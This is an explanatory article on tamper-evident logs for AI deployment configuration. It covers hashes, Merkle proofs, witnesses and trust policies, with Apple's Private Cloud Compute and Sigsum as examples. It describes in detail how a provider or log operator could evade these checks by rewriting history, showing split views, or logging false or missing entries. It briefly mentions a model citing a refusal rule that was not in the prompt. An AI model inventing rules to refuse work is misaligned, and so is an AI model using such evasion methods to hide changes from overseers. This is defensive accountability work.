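# Who should operate and witness logs of AI deployment configuration

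## What a configuration log records and how its operator can cheat

A configuration log is a running record, which nobody can quietly alter, of the changes that an AI provider (the company that serves an AI system) makes to what it serves. The technique comes from web security. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate signed by a certification authority, but a careless or compromised authority can sign one for an impostor. Certificate Transparency, first specified in 2013, counters this by putting certificates into public logs, where a site's owner can spot any they didn't request. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), which specifies the scheme's second version, notes that the mechanism would work for "any form of binary data". Google runs a similar log for software packages in the Go programming language, and AI systems are a newer candidate.

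### What counts as configuration

Deployment configuration is everything besides the user's input that determines how a deployed AI system behaves. The best-known part is the weights, the numbers that training produces. The other parts include the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider puts ahead of every conversation), filters that block some inputs and outputs, routing rules that decide which model answers each request, and the software that runs the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) adds the tools a model may use, the documents it can retrieve and the computation it may spend on an answer.

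Any of these can change behaviour while the weights stay the same. Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own service lacks, so the same GPT-5 model behaves differently depending on where a customer buys it. Together AI discloses that it serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b at reduced numerical precision, while Groq serves the same weights without disclosing the precision. With routing, even the model can differ from the one the customer named. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) therefore proposes a receipt for each answer, with separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered. A configuration log instead has one entry for each change to the routing rule and does not record individual conversations.

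A single change can matter a great deal. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of the company xAI, made frequent antisemitic comments after an unauthorized change to its system prompt, as Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, recounts. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a set of fields for recording such events, including an event type for changes to a live system. Adapted to an imaginary provider, an entry for a system-prompt change might look like this:

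```
event_type     ServingConfigChanged
timestamp      2026-11-30T14:05:00Z
actor          assistant-release-team
model_id       example-4-2026-10-01
deployment_id  consumer-chat
item           system prompt
old_hash       4be1...77a0
new_hash       9c07...e31d
description    "Shorter answers to medical questions"
approval       release-board-0412
signature      (the provider's)
```

The entry contains a hash of the prompt, which is a fixed-length fingerprint of the text. Anyone with the text can recompute the hash, and changing even one comma changes it completely, but nobody can work back from the hash to the text. A provider with a secret prompt can mix in random data, called a salt, so that outsiders cannot test guesses at the wording. *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda's step-by-step construction of a small public log, gives another reason for using hashes. A log never deletes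 anything, so any unwanted plain text that someone gets into it stays there permanently. With only hashes in the log, the provider has to keep the originals safe, because outsiders cannot tell a lost original from a withheld one.

### The missing link to safety evaluations

Providers already publish a good deal about safety, but outsiders cannot connect it to the system that answers them. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reviewed the public documents of 13 providers (7 model developers and 6 hosting companies). None met its full test for a chain of custody, meaning a documented link from the evaluated model to the system that users reach. The documents did not consistently give the version of the evaluated model, provide an identifier for the served version that a customer's software could read,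 or explain when a change in behaviour triggers a new evaluation or narrows an old safety claim.

The same paper reports four small probes of live systems. One compared different endpoints serving DeepSeek V3, one compared languages within a single deployment, one repeated deterministic tests over 30 days, and one looked at answers that steer away from a dangerous request without refusing it. Observable behaviour varied in all four probes. Because no document tied the systems to a particular evaluated version, an outsider could not reliably tell whether the variation came from the weights, a filter, the host's setup or something else.

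Abraham and Bucknall found much the same for nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven publish numerical safety results, but none lets an outsider trace a response back to the evaluation of the system that produced it. In their worked example, the GPT-5 safety report gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers call dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report does not specify which dated version earned the scores. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Anthropic came closest because it names the fixed version it evaluated, but customers must still trust the company that this version, with the same prompt and filters, is the one answering.

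Both reviews measured public documentation, and Abraham and Bucknall note that a low score is not evidence of misconduct. A configuration log would supply part of the missing documentation by recording a dated, permanent fingerprint of each configuration served, which a safety report could then cite.

### A log of four entries

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, which Ojewale and colleagues use in their prototype. Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so an edit to an old record breaks the links that follow. But a checker has to replay the whole chain. A Merkle tree, the structure behind Certificate Transparency, gives the same evidence with far shorter proofs.

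Suppose a provider has logged its weights (entry 0), a filter (entry 1), the system-prompt change above (entry 2) and a routing rule (entry 3). Each entry gets a leaf hash, L0 = H(0, entry 0) and so on, where H is the hash function. Hashing the leaves in pairs gives N01 = H(1, L0, L1) and N23 = H(1, L2, L3), and hashing those two together gives the root, R4 = H(1, N01, N23). The leading 0 or 1 stops anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

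```
                R4
             /      \
         N01          N23
        /   \        /   \
      L0     L1    L2     L3
      |      |     |      |
  weights filter prompt routing
```

If anyone alters a character of the prompt entry, L2 changes, and with it N23 and R4. So the root stands for all four entries at once. The log operator, whoever runs the log's server and holds its signing key, publishes it in a checkpoint, a signed statement of the log's size and root hash:

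```
example-provider/config-log
4
(R4)
(the log's signature)
```

Suppose a customer has the prompt entry and this checkpoint, and wants to check whether the log contains the entry. The operator sends an inclusion proof of two hashes, L3 and N01. The customer computes L2 from the entry, combines it with L3 to get N23, then combines N01 with N23. If the result equals R4, the entry is in the log. The customer doesn't have to download the other three entries, and even for a log of a million entries, twenty hashes are enough.

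A consistency proof shows that a later checkpoint only adds entries to an earlier one. When the log held three entries, L2 had no other leaf to pair with, so the root was R3 = H(1, N01, L2). Someone who kept that checkpoint asks the operator to prove that the new one extends it, and the operator sends L2, L3 and N01. The holder rebuilds R3 from N01 and L2 and compares it with the old checkpoint, then rebuilds R4 from all three hashes and compares it with the new one. If both match, the same N01 and L2 went into both roots, so the first three entries have not changed. Laurie and colleagues give the maximum length of such a proof for a log of n entries as log₂ n, rounded up, plus one, which is 21 hashes for a million entries.

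### Who does the checking

All this arithmetic protects people only if somebody outside holds the checkpoints and does the sums. Besides the provider, which submits an entry for each change, and the log operator, which may or may not be the same company, a working log involves some or all of these parties:

- A witness is an outside party that signs a checkpoint only if it extends the last one the witness signed for that log. Under the specification *tlog cosignature*, the signature (a cosignature) attests that, at a stated time, the largest consistent version the witness had seen had this root hash. The witness need not read a single entry.
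- A monitor reads the entries and raises an alarm about suspicious ones. On the web, according to the Certificate Transparency project, companies and individuals run monitors for themselves, and site owners can subscribe to one as a service.
- An auditor has the right to see and judge the content behind the entries, such as the full text of a prompt.
- A verifier is the software or person that accepts a configuration only with valid proof that it is in the log. Go's download tool plays this part for software packages: it checks an inclusion proof for every package it fetches.

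Monitoring is laborious because an ordinary log cannot prove that a search returned every match, so a monitor has to download every entry even if it needs only a few. It is also the job that people forget. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, a guide for log builders, compares an unmonitored log to shop security cameras that nobody watches, which can help explain a theft afterwards but can't help stop it. The guide also separates checks on the operator's conduct from checks on what the entries claim, and warns that "Lies can also be recorded in logs". The failures below include both misconduct in running the log and false claims in its entries.

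### Five ways to cheat

The first way an operator can cheat is by rewriting history. Suppose the prompt in entry 2 told the model to play down a drug's side effects, and a patient sues. The log operator replaces entry 2 with a milder prompt and rebuilds the tree. The new tree is valid on its own, and a newcomer who asks for an inclusion proof will get a valid one. But N01 and the new leaf no longer hash to R3, so the operator cannot give a valid consistency proof to anyone who kept the three-entry checkpoint. A witness always has an earlier checkpoint to compare, so it will refuse to cosign. A monitor with a full copy of the log can also identify the altered entry. The rewrite still succeeds if every outsider has discarded the old checkpoints.

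In a split view, the operator shows different histories to different people. Everyone agrees on the first three entries and on R3. For the fourth, the operator prepares two versions: a routing rule that sends a tenth of paying customers to a cheaper model, and a harmless rule. The customers' verifiers get the first version because they need proof of the rule in force, and the monitors get the second because they would object to the first. This is harder to catch because both versions extend R3 correctly, so each group receives valid consistency proofs.

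The operator has now signed two different roots for a log of size four, and anyone who compares the two checkpoints can prove the fraud. But the two groups may never compare them. Laurie and colleagues concede that a log that shows inconsistent views can get around the checks in their specification, so clients have to treat each log as a trusted third party. The usual remedy is to have witnesses cosign checkpoints. An honest witness that has signed one four-entry root will not sign the other, so verifiers and monitors who require cosignatures from enough of the same witnesses should end up with the same history.

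An operator can also refuse or delay an entry. If a provider tightens a filter on Friday after a child-safety failure and an outside log operator leaves the entry out until Monday, the provider has to spend three days serving either the old filter or one that verifiers will reject. A friendly operator might also hold back an embarrassing entry until a parliamentary hearing is over. Web certificate logs have delayed entries without any malice. Older logs return a signed promise to include a certificate within a set time, conventionally 24 hours, and Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, reports several incidents in which important logs broke that promise. Let's Encrypt, the certification authority behind that plan, has moved to a design in which the log responds only once the certificate is in the tree.

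Whoever holds a signed promise to include an entry can demand the inclusion proof and publish the operator's failure to produce it. If the operator refuses an entry outright, no signed promise exists. The provider knows about the refusal and can complain, and a verifier will notice the missing proof, but neither can easily show an outsider who was at fault. The practical answer is a second operator. Witnesses help little here because they cannot see an entry that never reached the log. The times on their cosignatures do expose a related trick that Valsorda overlooked in the first version, in which an operator hides recent entries from a monitor by serving it an old checkpoint as current.

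Rewriting, split views and withheld entries are misconduct in keeping the log, and the choice of operator and witnesses determines how hard each is to get away with. That choice does almost nothing to stop a provider from failing to report a change or misreporting it, because an honest operator and honest witnesses would still preserve the incomplete or inaccurate record.

An unlogged change can be mundane, as when an engineer loosens a filter at two in the morning through an emergency channel and nobody logs it. The unauthorized edit to Grok's prompt is the sort of change that could easily go unlogged, since a person who bypasses approval may also bypass the log. Every proof still checks out because none of them covers the missing entry, and monitors reading the log can't see the change. The analogy with the web is weakest here. A browser has the certificate and Go's tool has the package,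 so each can compute a hash and require proof that it is in the log. A chatbot's user can't do this because they have only the answer.

Outsiders would struggle to infer the change from the model's answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for catching a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, and found the software-only ones unreliable. Statistical tests on the text need many queries and miss subtle substitutions, and methods that use the model's own probability scores fail because inference varies from run to run. Asking the model about its configuration is no more reliable. In a June 2026 test on the forum LessWrong, *the name is not the model*, about one in ten refusals from one serving route cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in the tester's prompt, while none from another route did. The model may have invented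 the rule or a hidden layer may have supplied it, and a caller cannot tell which.

So the evidence has to come from the running system. One source is hardware attestation, in which an isolated part of the processor hashes the files it loads and signs the result with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a design in which such a signature shows that the approved model and prompt were loaded, and the signed result then goes into an append-only log. A provider could also put a verifier inside its serving machines so that they load only configurations that have an inclusion proof, but attestation would then have to show that the verifier was running. Chan mentions attestation as a way to match the prompt in production with the published one, and notes that it may slow the system down. Attestation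 also covers only what the processor measured, so it would miss a filter or router on another machine. A low-tech alternative is to give an auditor access to the production servers.

Finally, a provider can log a false description. Suppose the sample entry describes the change as "Shorter answers to medical questions", but the new prompt also tells the model to recommend a sponsor's clinics. A monitor sees only a plausible description and a hash, so it has no reason to suspect anything. If the provider logged the hash of the true prompt, an auditor who obtains that prompt can check it against the entry and read the line about the clinics. The audit fails if the provider logged the hash of a prompt without that line, gave that prompt to the auditor, and ran another one, because the auditor's copy matches the log and only the prompt on the servers differs.

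Hashes alone do not close this gap. Replicate, a hosting company, labels each deployment with a hash of its content, and Abraham and Bucknall conclude that an evaluator can later confirm that the served files are identical to the evaluated ones. That seems a little generous, because a caller who sees the label still relies on Replicate to run the files behind it. Somebody has to compare the log with the machines to catch either the false description or the unlogged change.

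Someone must still hold the log's key, and there are six main ways to assign that job and the job of checking the log. The provider can run the log alone and rely on the public to keep its checkpoints, or run it with outside witnesses who cosign. It can also hand the log to one outside company or submit every entry to several independent operators. A regulator can host the log, or the log can be held in escrow, where the checkpoints are public but only named auditors can read the contents.

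## The provider runs the log alone

The provider is the natural choice to keep the log because it knows about every change first. An outside operator learns of a new system prompt only when the provider submits it. A provider that runs its own log can make logging a step in its release process, so that no server loads a new prompt until it has been logged.

A provider that runs its own log also doesn't depend on anyone else's uptime, so an outside operator's outage can't delay an urgent fix to a filter. Apple requires 99% uptime from the certificate logs in its web-security program, which still allows more than three and a half days of downtime a year.

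A provider that runs the log alone doesn't have to share confidential information with an outside operator. Hashes hide a prompt's wording from any operator, but the dates, model names and descriptions beside them could reveal to an outside operator's staff that a new model is about to be released.

It is also clear who is responsible when something goes wrong. If an entry is missing from a log run by an outside operator, the provider and the operator can blame each other. A provider that runs its own log can't do this, and if two contradictory checkpoints carry its signature, they are evidence against it alone.

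*PALA-1* (Sparysh and Verteletskyi, 2026), an internet draft, proposes an audit format for AI systems and robots that policy or distance cuts off from any outside service. The records form a hash chain, and each can include a hash of the model and another of its configuration. An auditor can still check the chain if the owner encrypts a record's contents or destroys the key to them. Records aren't signed individually because signing took at least 45 times as much computation as hashing in the draft's measurements. That is a reasonable argument for a robot that writes thousands of records in a session, but it doesn't apply to a cloud provider that changes its configuration a few times a day on servers that are always online.

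### How Apple's devices use its log

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the main working example of an AI service whose provider publishes a log of its software. It handles requests that are too demanding for the models on iPhones and other Apple devices. Apple promises that not even its own staff can read those requests, and the log lets outsiders check which software that promise depends on. The steps below come from the original design post, Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024), and from Apple's system description in a 2026 audit report by the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY).

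1. Apple publishes a release's measurements, which are hashes of its code, in an append-only log.
2. Apple signs the list of programs that a particular server may run. The server's Secure Enclave, an isolated security processor, loads the list, and nobody can add to it while the server is running.
3. Before a server enters service, staff from three Apple teams hold a ceremony in which a software toolkit compares the server's measurements with the approved values in the log. Each server has to pass five checks before Apple's offline certification authority issues it a certificate.
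4. When a user's request needs the cloud, the device receives a set of candidate servers and checks their certificates and attestations.
5. The device encrypts the key to the request only for servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log.

A server with unlisted software never gets a usable key, so it can't read the request. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, write a rule of this kind as a formula:

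```
A(B) = VerifyAttestation(m(B)) AND m(B) is in L
```

Here B is the server's program, m(B) its measurement and L the log. The device accepts the server only if both halves are true.

The formula has no term for an outside signature. In Apple's system, an independent observer monitors the inspection of new hardware, and another company runs the relay that hides users' internet addresses from Apple. But neither Apple's design post nor its later posts on the system name anyone outside the company who cosigns the log. The design post also does not specify who holds the log's signing key. An outside cosigner may still exist. According to a contents list captured by ConductAtlas, the security guide has an appendix on the protocol for communicating with the log, and a cosigning requirement would belong there.

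The log may also cover less than a full deployment configuration. Apple promises to log all the code on its servers, but the same contents list includes a chapter on properties that Apple can change while a server is running. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) may have encountered such a property in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*. They overwrote the signature on a device's access token with zeros, and the service still answered, although Apple's published source code includes a check of that signature. The check seems to be switched off. If a setting disabled it, the code's hash would be the same either way, and the log would record the difference only if it had a separate entry for the setting.

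### What outsiders can inspect

Apple publishes the software image of every production release within 90 days of logging it, or once the relevant updates are out if that is sooner. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* (2024) introduced a virtual research environment in which anyone with a suitable Mac can list the releases, check the log's consistency, download the binaries, and run or modify them. Apple also released the source code of some key components and offered bounties of up to $1,000,000 for security flaws. No listed bounty category covers a log that shows different histories to different people, though Apple will consider any serious problem.

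The 90-day allowance means a harmful release could serve users for up to three months before anyone outside Apple can examine it. Even then, examining it is hard because, as Dittmar and colleagues point out, Apple does not release the full source code, and researchers cannot rebuild the binaries from source to confirm that the two match.

Husain and Nguyen showed how much depends on somebody doing that work. They built two small servers and a client that accepted only attested, logged programs. One server processed photographs and kept nothing. The other returned the same photographs but secretly ran one training step of a small neural network on each, and stored about 48 kilobytes of the result. For one neuron in the network's first layer, the stored weight gradient equals the bias gradient multiplied by the input, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers a 64-by-64-pixel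 copy of the picture almost exactly.

The client accepted both servers for all 27 photographs, and the servers returned images that were identical byte for byte. When Husain and Nguyen removed the second program from the log, the client rejected it, so the check worked. This was a simulation, not a test of Apple's servers, and it assumed that the bad program was already in the log. Within those limits, the result is convincing. A log entry identifies the program, but a person still has to find out what the program does.

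### Google's data centres and the 2026 audit

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (2026) describes servers with NVIDIA graphics processors, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the fleet to make it harder to add a tampered machine. For components that an attacker could use to extract user data, the attestation relies on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so a forger would have to defeat more than one vendor's hardware. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

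The extension spreads trust in the hardware over several companies, but it does not do the same for the log. Apple keeps the hardware ledger itself, and its devices accept only software that Apple has approved. Google hosts machines, and Apple's announcement gives it no role as a witness. (Meta made a different choice and has Cloudflare keep a log for it.)

EY's audit is outside evidence that supports the third step above, but its subject is narrow. In a SOC 3 report, a standard type of report on a service company's internal controls, EY concluded that Apple's controls over provisioning, the process that prepares and certifies servers, were effective. The report covers May 2025 to April 2026.

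EY states that it gives no assurance about the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services, and it did not examine the three data-centre companies that provide physical security for Apple. Its report describes no test of whether the log stayed append-only or whether everyone saw the same version. Ordinary users may not rely on the report, because EY wrote it for Apple, members of Apple's research-device program and enterprise customers. Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, also count the report as evidence about provisioning only. They add that the research environment is not itself evidence that anyone has completed a test. Both work for Google, which is Apple's competitor as well as its host, but their reading matches EY's statement of scope.

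### Why a hash chain does not restrain its keeper

A device that insists on logged software is only as safe as the log. A simple hash chain of four entries shows how little work a rewrite takes:

```
h0 = H(entry 0)
h1 = H(h0, entry 1)
h2 = H(h1, entry 2)
h3 = H(h2, entry 3)
```

Editing only entry 2 breaks the link to h3, but the keeper can recompute h2 and then h3 so that every link fits again. A Merkle tree can be rebuilt the same way. Rebuilding takes one hash per entry, so a laptop can rebuild a chain of a million entries in seconds. Signatures don't prevent this, because the keeper has the signing key. The keeper can also keep both chains and show different ones to different people, which is called a split view.

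Sparysh and Verteletskyi therefore insist that a checker report the answers to three questions separately:

| Question | What the checker needs | What the check can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Is the log internally consistent? | Only the log | Edited, reordered or missing records in a chain that nobody has rebuilt |
| Is it complete? | The latest hash, saved outside the log | A missing end, or a replaced history |
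| Did it exist at a given time? | A receipt from an outside witness | A whole history invented later |

Sparysh and Verteletskyi's test chain has twelve records. If someone deletes the last one, the other eleven still pass every internal check, and only a comparison with the saved hash reveals the deletion. An owner can also replace the whole chain with a new one and present the device as new. A security chip that proves the device's identity does not prevent this, because it will sign any chain. The saved hash does not protect against the owner if the owner keeps it too. Sparysh and Verteletskyi call this lowest level of assurance "self-diagnostics", and a log that a provider keeps and checks by itself gives outsiders no more assurance than that.

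A checkpoint saved by an outsider changes this, but only for the entries it covers. If a journalist saves the signed checkpoint of a three-entry log on 1 March, and the log has ten entries by 1 April, the provider can still rewrite the last seven without contradicting it. The provider can rewrite new entries this way until an outsider saves the next checkpoint, which gives it up to an hour if checkpoints are saved hourly and up to a month if they are saved monthly. If the journalist had saved only an unsigned hash, the provider could claim that the journalist made it up.

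Saved checkpoints protect less against a split view, in which the provider shows different users different versions of the log. A split view can last for years if nobody compares the versions. *Gyokuro* (2026), a design for private database lookups, relies on outside monitors for this reason, and mentions blockchains and direct comparison between users as alternatives. Apple's own rules for outside certificate logs forbid conflicting views.

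### When many readers are enough

Defenders of a provider-run log can reasonably reply that if devices refuse unlisted software, a provider that wants to run something secret must either list it where researchers can find it or show some devices a false log. Both are risky when many outsiders are checking. Transparency.dev goes further and argues that nobody needs to trust the operator when people run all the checks, including the monitoring they tend to forget.

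A provider's risk of being caught showing a false log depends on how many customers see it. Suppose one customer in a thousand uses software that saves checkpoints and compares them with those of outside monitors. If the provider shows a false log to n customers without knowing which ones check, the chance that none of them do is 0.999 to the power n. For 5,000 customers that is about 0.7%, so the fraud will almost certainly be detected. For a single customer it is 99.9%. The risk of detection therefore strongly deters a provider from secretly moving a tenth of its customers to a cheaper model, but hardly deters it from giving one politician a special configuration.

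Apple makes it hard to single out a user. Requests arrive through the outside relay with no identity attached, so the equipment that assigns them to servers cannot tell who sent them. The same defence would protect the log if devices also looked up its entries anonymously, but the design post describes using the relay only for requests.

The reply also assumes that the checking software is honest. On an iPhone, Apple writes that software and can replace it with an update. Chung and Badhe exclude a fully malicious operating system maker from their analysis, since it could read the files on the device anyway. So the device's refusal is a strong defence against a rogue employee or an intruder in the data centre, but a weaker one against Apple as a company. It still offers some protection against Apple, because outsiders can reverse-engineer the software, as Dittmar and colleagues did with the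 iPhone and Mac versions.

Most AI providers could not make this reply today, because their customers see only the answers and few outsiders have a reason to save checkpoints. A provider could give its business customers a small program that fetches each new checkpoint, checks it against the previous one and posts it where other customers can compare it with theirs. If too few customers would run the program, the provider needs named outsiders who commit to comparing the checkpoints and cosigning the result.

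## The provider runs the log and outside witnesses sign it

Customers who want to compare checkpoints need a channel that the provider doesn't control. *Fortress* (2026), a paper on a log design that draws on users' social ties, explains why. If Alice and Bob can reach each other only through the provider's server, the provider can show them different logs and alter any message that would reveal the difference. Signing the messages doesn't help if Alice and Bob also get each other's keys from that server. A comparison page on the provider's website would have the same flaw.

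With witnesses, customers no longer need to talk to one another. A customer's software holds the public keys of several outside organisations and accepts a checkpoint only if enough of them have signed it. Supporters argue that a provider can then keep its own log without anyone having to trust its honesty.

### Stolen keys and secret signatures

*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposed witness cosigning for organisations whose signatures many computers accept automatically, such as certification authorities and software publishers. Without witnesses, someone who steals a publisher's key, or a government that coerces the publisher, can get a false update signed and send it to a single victim without anyone else seeing it.

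The public logs of the time were a weak defence against this. Browsers usually checked them only after loading a page, when malicious software might already have disabled the check. An attacker who controlled the victim's internet connection could also block access to honest log servers. Syta and colleagues wrote that an attacker with the keys of one certification authority and two log servers could defeat Certificate Transparency.

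Under their proposal, the publisher collects signatures from a large and varied group of witnesses before any computer will accept its statement. An attacker must either obtain the keys of as many witnesses as the victim's software requires, or show the false statement to an honest witness, who can publish it. Even if the witness doesn't recognise the statement as false, the risk of exposure makes a stolen key less useful to someone who needs secrecy.

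Syta and colleagues designed their protocol, CoSi, for thousands of witnesses. It merges all the signatures into one of about 100 bytes, and in a test with simulated network delays, 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in about two seconds. Collecting separate signatures became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. Present-day logs still use witnesses but don't merge their signatures, because there are few enough to list one after another.

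### How a witness decides whether to sign

The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* is a shared specification for requesting these signatures. A witness has a list of the logs it serves, with their public keys, and for each log it has to store only the latest checkpoint it has verified. Suppose the example provider's log has grown from three entries to four. Its server sends each witness this request:

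```
old 3
(L2)
(L3)
(N01)

example-provider/config-log
4
(R4)
(the log's signature)
```

The first line gives the size of the last checkpoint that the witness signed. The three hashes are the consistency proof, and the rest is the new checkpoint. The witness then works through these steps:

1. It looks for the log's name in its list and rejects a log it doesn't know.
2. It checks the log's signature against the key in the list.
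3. It compares the old size in the request with the size in its own records. If they differ, it refuses and replies with the size it has, so that an honest server can try again with the right proof.
4. It checks the consistency proof from its stored root, R3, to the new root, R4. If the log has not grown, the two roots must be identical.
5. It saves the new checkpoint and only then returns its cosignature, which includes the time.

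The witness has to compare checkpoints and save the new one in a single uninterrupted operation. Otherwise, if two requests arrive together, it could end up storing the older checkpoint and might later sign a second version of the entries between the two.

The fourth step stops the split view over the routing rule, because the two versions have the same size but different roots. The witness may also keep the refused request as evidence against the provider.

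Developers on the mailing list for Sigsum, a free-software log project, interpret a cosignature as claiming that the witness has seen this tree under this log's key, that it had seen nothing newer from the log at the stated time, and that the tree contains every entry it has cosigned for that log. The third claim gives no assurance the first time a witness signs for a log, because the witness has no earlier checkpoint to compare. A provider that replaced all its witnesses at once could therefore replace the log's history without detection, unless someone had kept an old checkpoint.

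A single cosignature also doesn't rule out a split view. It means only that nobody has shown that witness a conflicting version, according to another thread on the Sigsum mailing list. Verifiers get their assurance from several independent witnesses signing the same root.

A witness that stores only the latest checkpoint can prove that someone changed the history, but it cannot restore the original entry. *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026) describes a certification authority whose cosigners therefore keep a full copy of the log and refuse to sign if entries are missing or out of order. These cosigners run in the same computing cluster as the authority and protect against an intruder who takes over one component. An AI provider's customers also need protection from the provider, so someone outside the provider has to run the witnesses.

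### Sigsum assumes the worst about the log

Sigsum, which launched in October 2021, has the most developed version of this arrangement. The company Glasklar Teknik leads its development, and Mullvad VPN funds it. Sigsum makes the use of signing keys public, so a software publisher can find out if someone else has signed a release with its key.

Sigsum's design document divides the work among five parties. The signer, such as a software publisher, submits a signed hash of each release. The log adds it to a Merkle tree, and the witnesses cosign the new checkpoint. The signer then sends users the release with proof that it is in the log, and each user's software checks that proof before accepting the release. A monitor reads the log and raises an alarm if a key has signed something unexpected.

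According to a poster by Möller, a Sigsum developer at Glasklar Teknik, each entry contains only a 32-byte hash of the data, a 32-byte hash of the signer's public key and a 64-byte signature. The log hashes the signer's submission again before storing it, which makes it hard to plant a chosen message in the log.

Sigsum's threat model, the list of what an attacker is assumed to control, is unusually pessimistic. It includes the signer's secret key and release distribution systems, the log's secret key and servers, and a few of the witnesses. Sigsum's example is the FBI's 2016 demand that Apple sign special software to help unlock the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers. By Sigsum's definition, the system is secure if a monitor can discover every signed hash that a user's software would accept. If enough witnesses follow the rules, the attacker can still stop the service but cannot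 get software accepted in secret.

This threat model is the best argument for letting an AI provider run its own log. Sigsum's design assumes that one attacker controls both the signer and the log, even though separate organisations can run them. An AI provider that submits the entries and runs the log has no more power than that attacker. Moving the log to another company would therefore add little protection against rewritten history or split views, because the witnesses provide that protection.

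With Sigsum, a user can still install a malicious release that is properly logged, and the monitor detects it only afterwards. In FOSDEM's *sigsum detecting rogue signatures through transparency* (2025), an audience member objected that anyone who forces a company to sign something will also force it to log the signature. Möller replied that the signature would then be visible in the log. That is a good answer for software that the public can download and inspect, but a weaker one for a configuration log, where the entry might be the hash of a secret prompt and look like any other entry.

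### Honest witnesses and false entries

Another listener at FOSDEM asked how a witness checks whether a release is legitimate. Möller answered that it doesn't, because it never looks at the entries. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* likewise says that witnesses for a log of device firmware can't check that the firmware is genuine.

So a perfectly witnessed log can still contain lies, and every witness would cosign the misleading description of the medical prompt in the earlier example. The claim that nobody needs to trust the log operator holds for the order and permanence of the entries, but not for their truth. When the operator is also the company that writes the entries, customers still have to trust it to write them truthfully.

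In Syta and colleagues' proposal, witnesses could also check that a publisher had released only one program under a given version number, or that a statement followed a published policy, and withhold their signatures if not. Today's witnesses skip these checks, which lets one small server handle many kinds of log. An AI provider could recruit a specialist witness to check, for example, that every prompt change has an approval number. But that witness would have to read the entries, and a mistaken refusal might delay a legitimate fix. Monitors and auditors are better suited to judging content because they can raise an alarm without blocking anything.

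Monitors can check a log most easily when they have something public to compare it with. A trial monitor for the encryption program age, an early user of Sigsum, compares the log with the project's public release page. A monitor could likewise compare an AI provider's log with its published release notes and ask about any entry missing from the notes.

Witnesses do make it harder for the provider to replace a false entry. If a court later obtains the true prompt, the provider cannot swap in a more accurate description and claim it was there all along.

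### Reading a trust policy

A verifier needs to know which log and which witnesses to accept. That information is in its trust policy, usually a short text file. Valsorda's keyserver, which lets people look up one another's encryption keys by email address, is a close parallel to an AI provider's log because one company, Geomys, runs both the service and its log. The policy from Valsorda looks like this, with the keys shortened and the web addresses left out:

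```
log      keyserver.geomys.org+16b3...
witness  TrustFabric  (key d804...)  (address)
witness  Mullvad      (key 67f7...)  (address)
witness  Geomys       (key a3e0...)  (address)
group    public 2 TrustFabric Mullvad Geomys
quorum   public
```

The `log` line contains the public key of the only log the verifier accepts. A post on the Sigsum mailing list explains why this matters even when the witnesses are honest. Witnesses will cosign any log on their lists, including one that nobody monitors. Without this line, a provider could open a second log, have the same witnesses cosign it, and hide its embarrassing configurations there.

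Each `witness` line contains a short name, a public key and an address. The log's server uses the address to request cosignatures, and the verifier ignores it. The verifier also ignores cosignatures from keys that aren't in the file, so a provider gains nothing by inventing witnesses.

The `group` line creates a group called "public", which is satisfied when any two of the three witnesses have signed. The `quorum` line makes that group the condition for accepting a proof. Geomys is one of the three, so it needs only one outside witness to reach the quorum.

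A policy for the example provider might leave the provider out and name four outside witnesses:

```
# Configurations that Example Provider serves
log      (config-log's key)  (address)

witness  university   (key)  (address)
witness  consumers    (key)  (address)
witness  insurer      (key)  (address)
witness  web-charity  (key)  (address)

group    outsiders 3 university consumers insurer web-charity
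quorum   outsiders
```

The log's address is optional, but monitors need it to find the log. Suppose a verifier receives the entry for the new system prompt, an inclusion proof and a checkpoint. The web charity's server was down, so the checkpoint has cosignatures from the university, the consumer association and the insurer. The verifier computes the root from the entry and the proof, checks the log's signature, counts the three valid cosignatures it needs and accepts the prompt. If a cosignature from the provider's own subsidiary replaced the insurer's, the verifier would count only two and reject the prompt.

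The verifier can do all of this offline because the provider sends the proof together with the configuration. Verification still works if the log later goes down, and the operator cannot learn who is checking which entry. In a system like Apple's, a device might reveal its identity when it looks up log entries. Sending the device the whole proof would address that weakness by removing the need for a lookup.

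However, the proof shows that an entry is in the log but, as Valsorda notes, not that it is the latest. A provider could withdraw a faulty prompt, quietly return to it a month later and still present a valid proof. To detect that, a verifier would need an up-to-date list of the configurations in force, or each entry would need an expiry date.

The policy file also has to reach the verifier safely, since anyone who can edit it can remove the witnesses. Until recently, Sigsum's users had to copy policies from web pages or download them as separate files. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes a simpler method in which the project's tools include policies that users select by name. A named policy should never change, so a new set of witnesses gets a new name.

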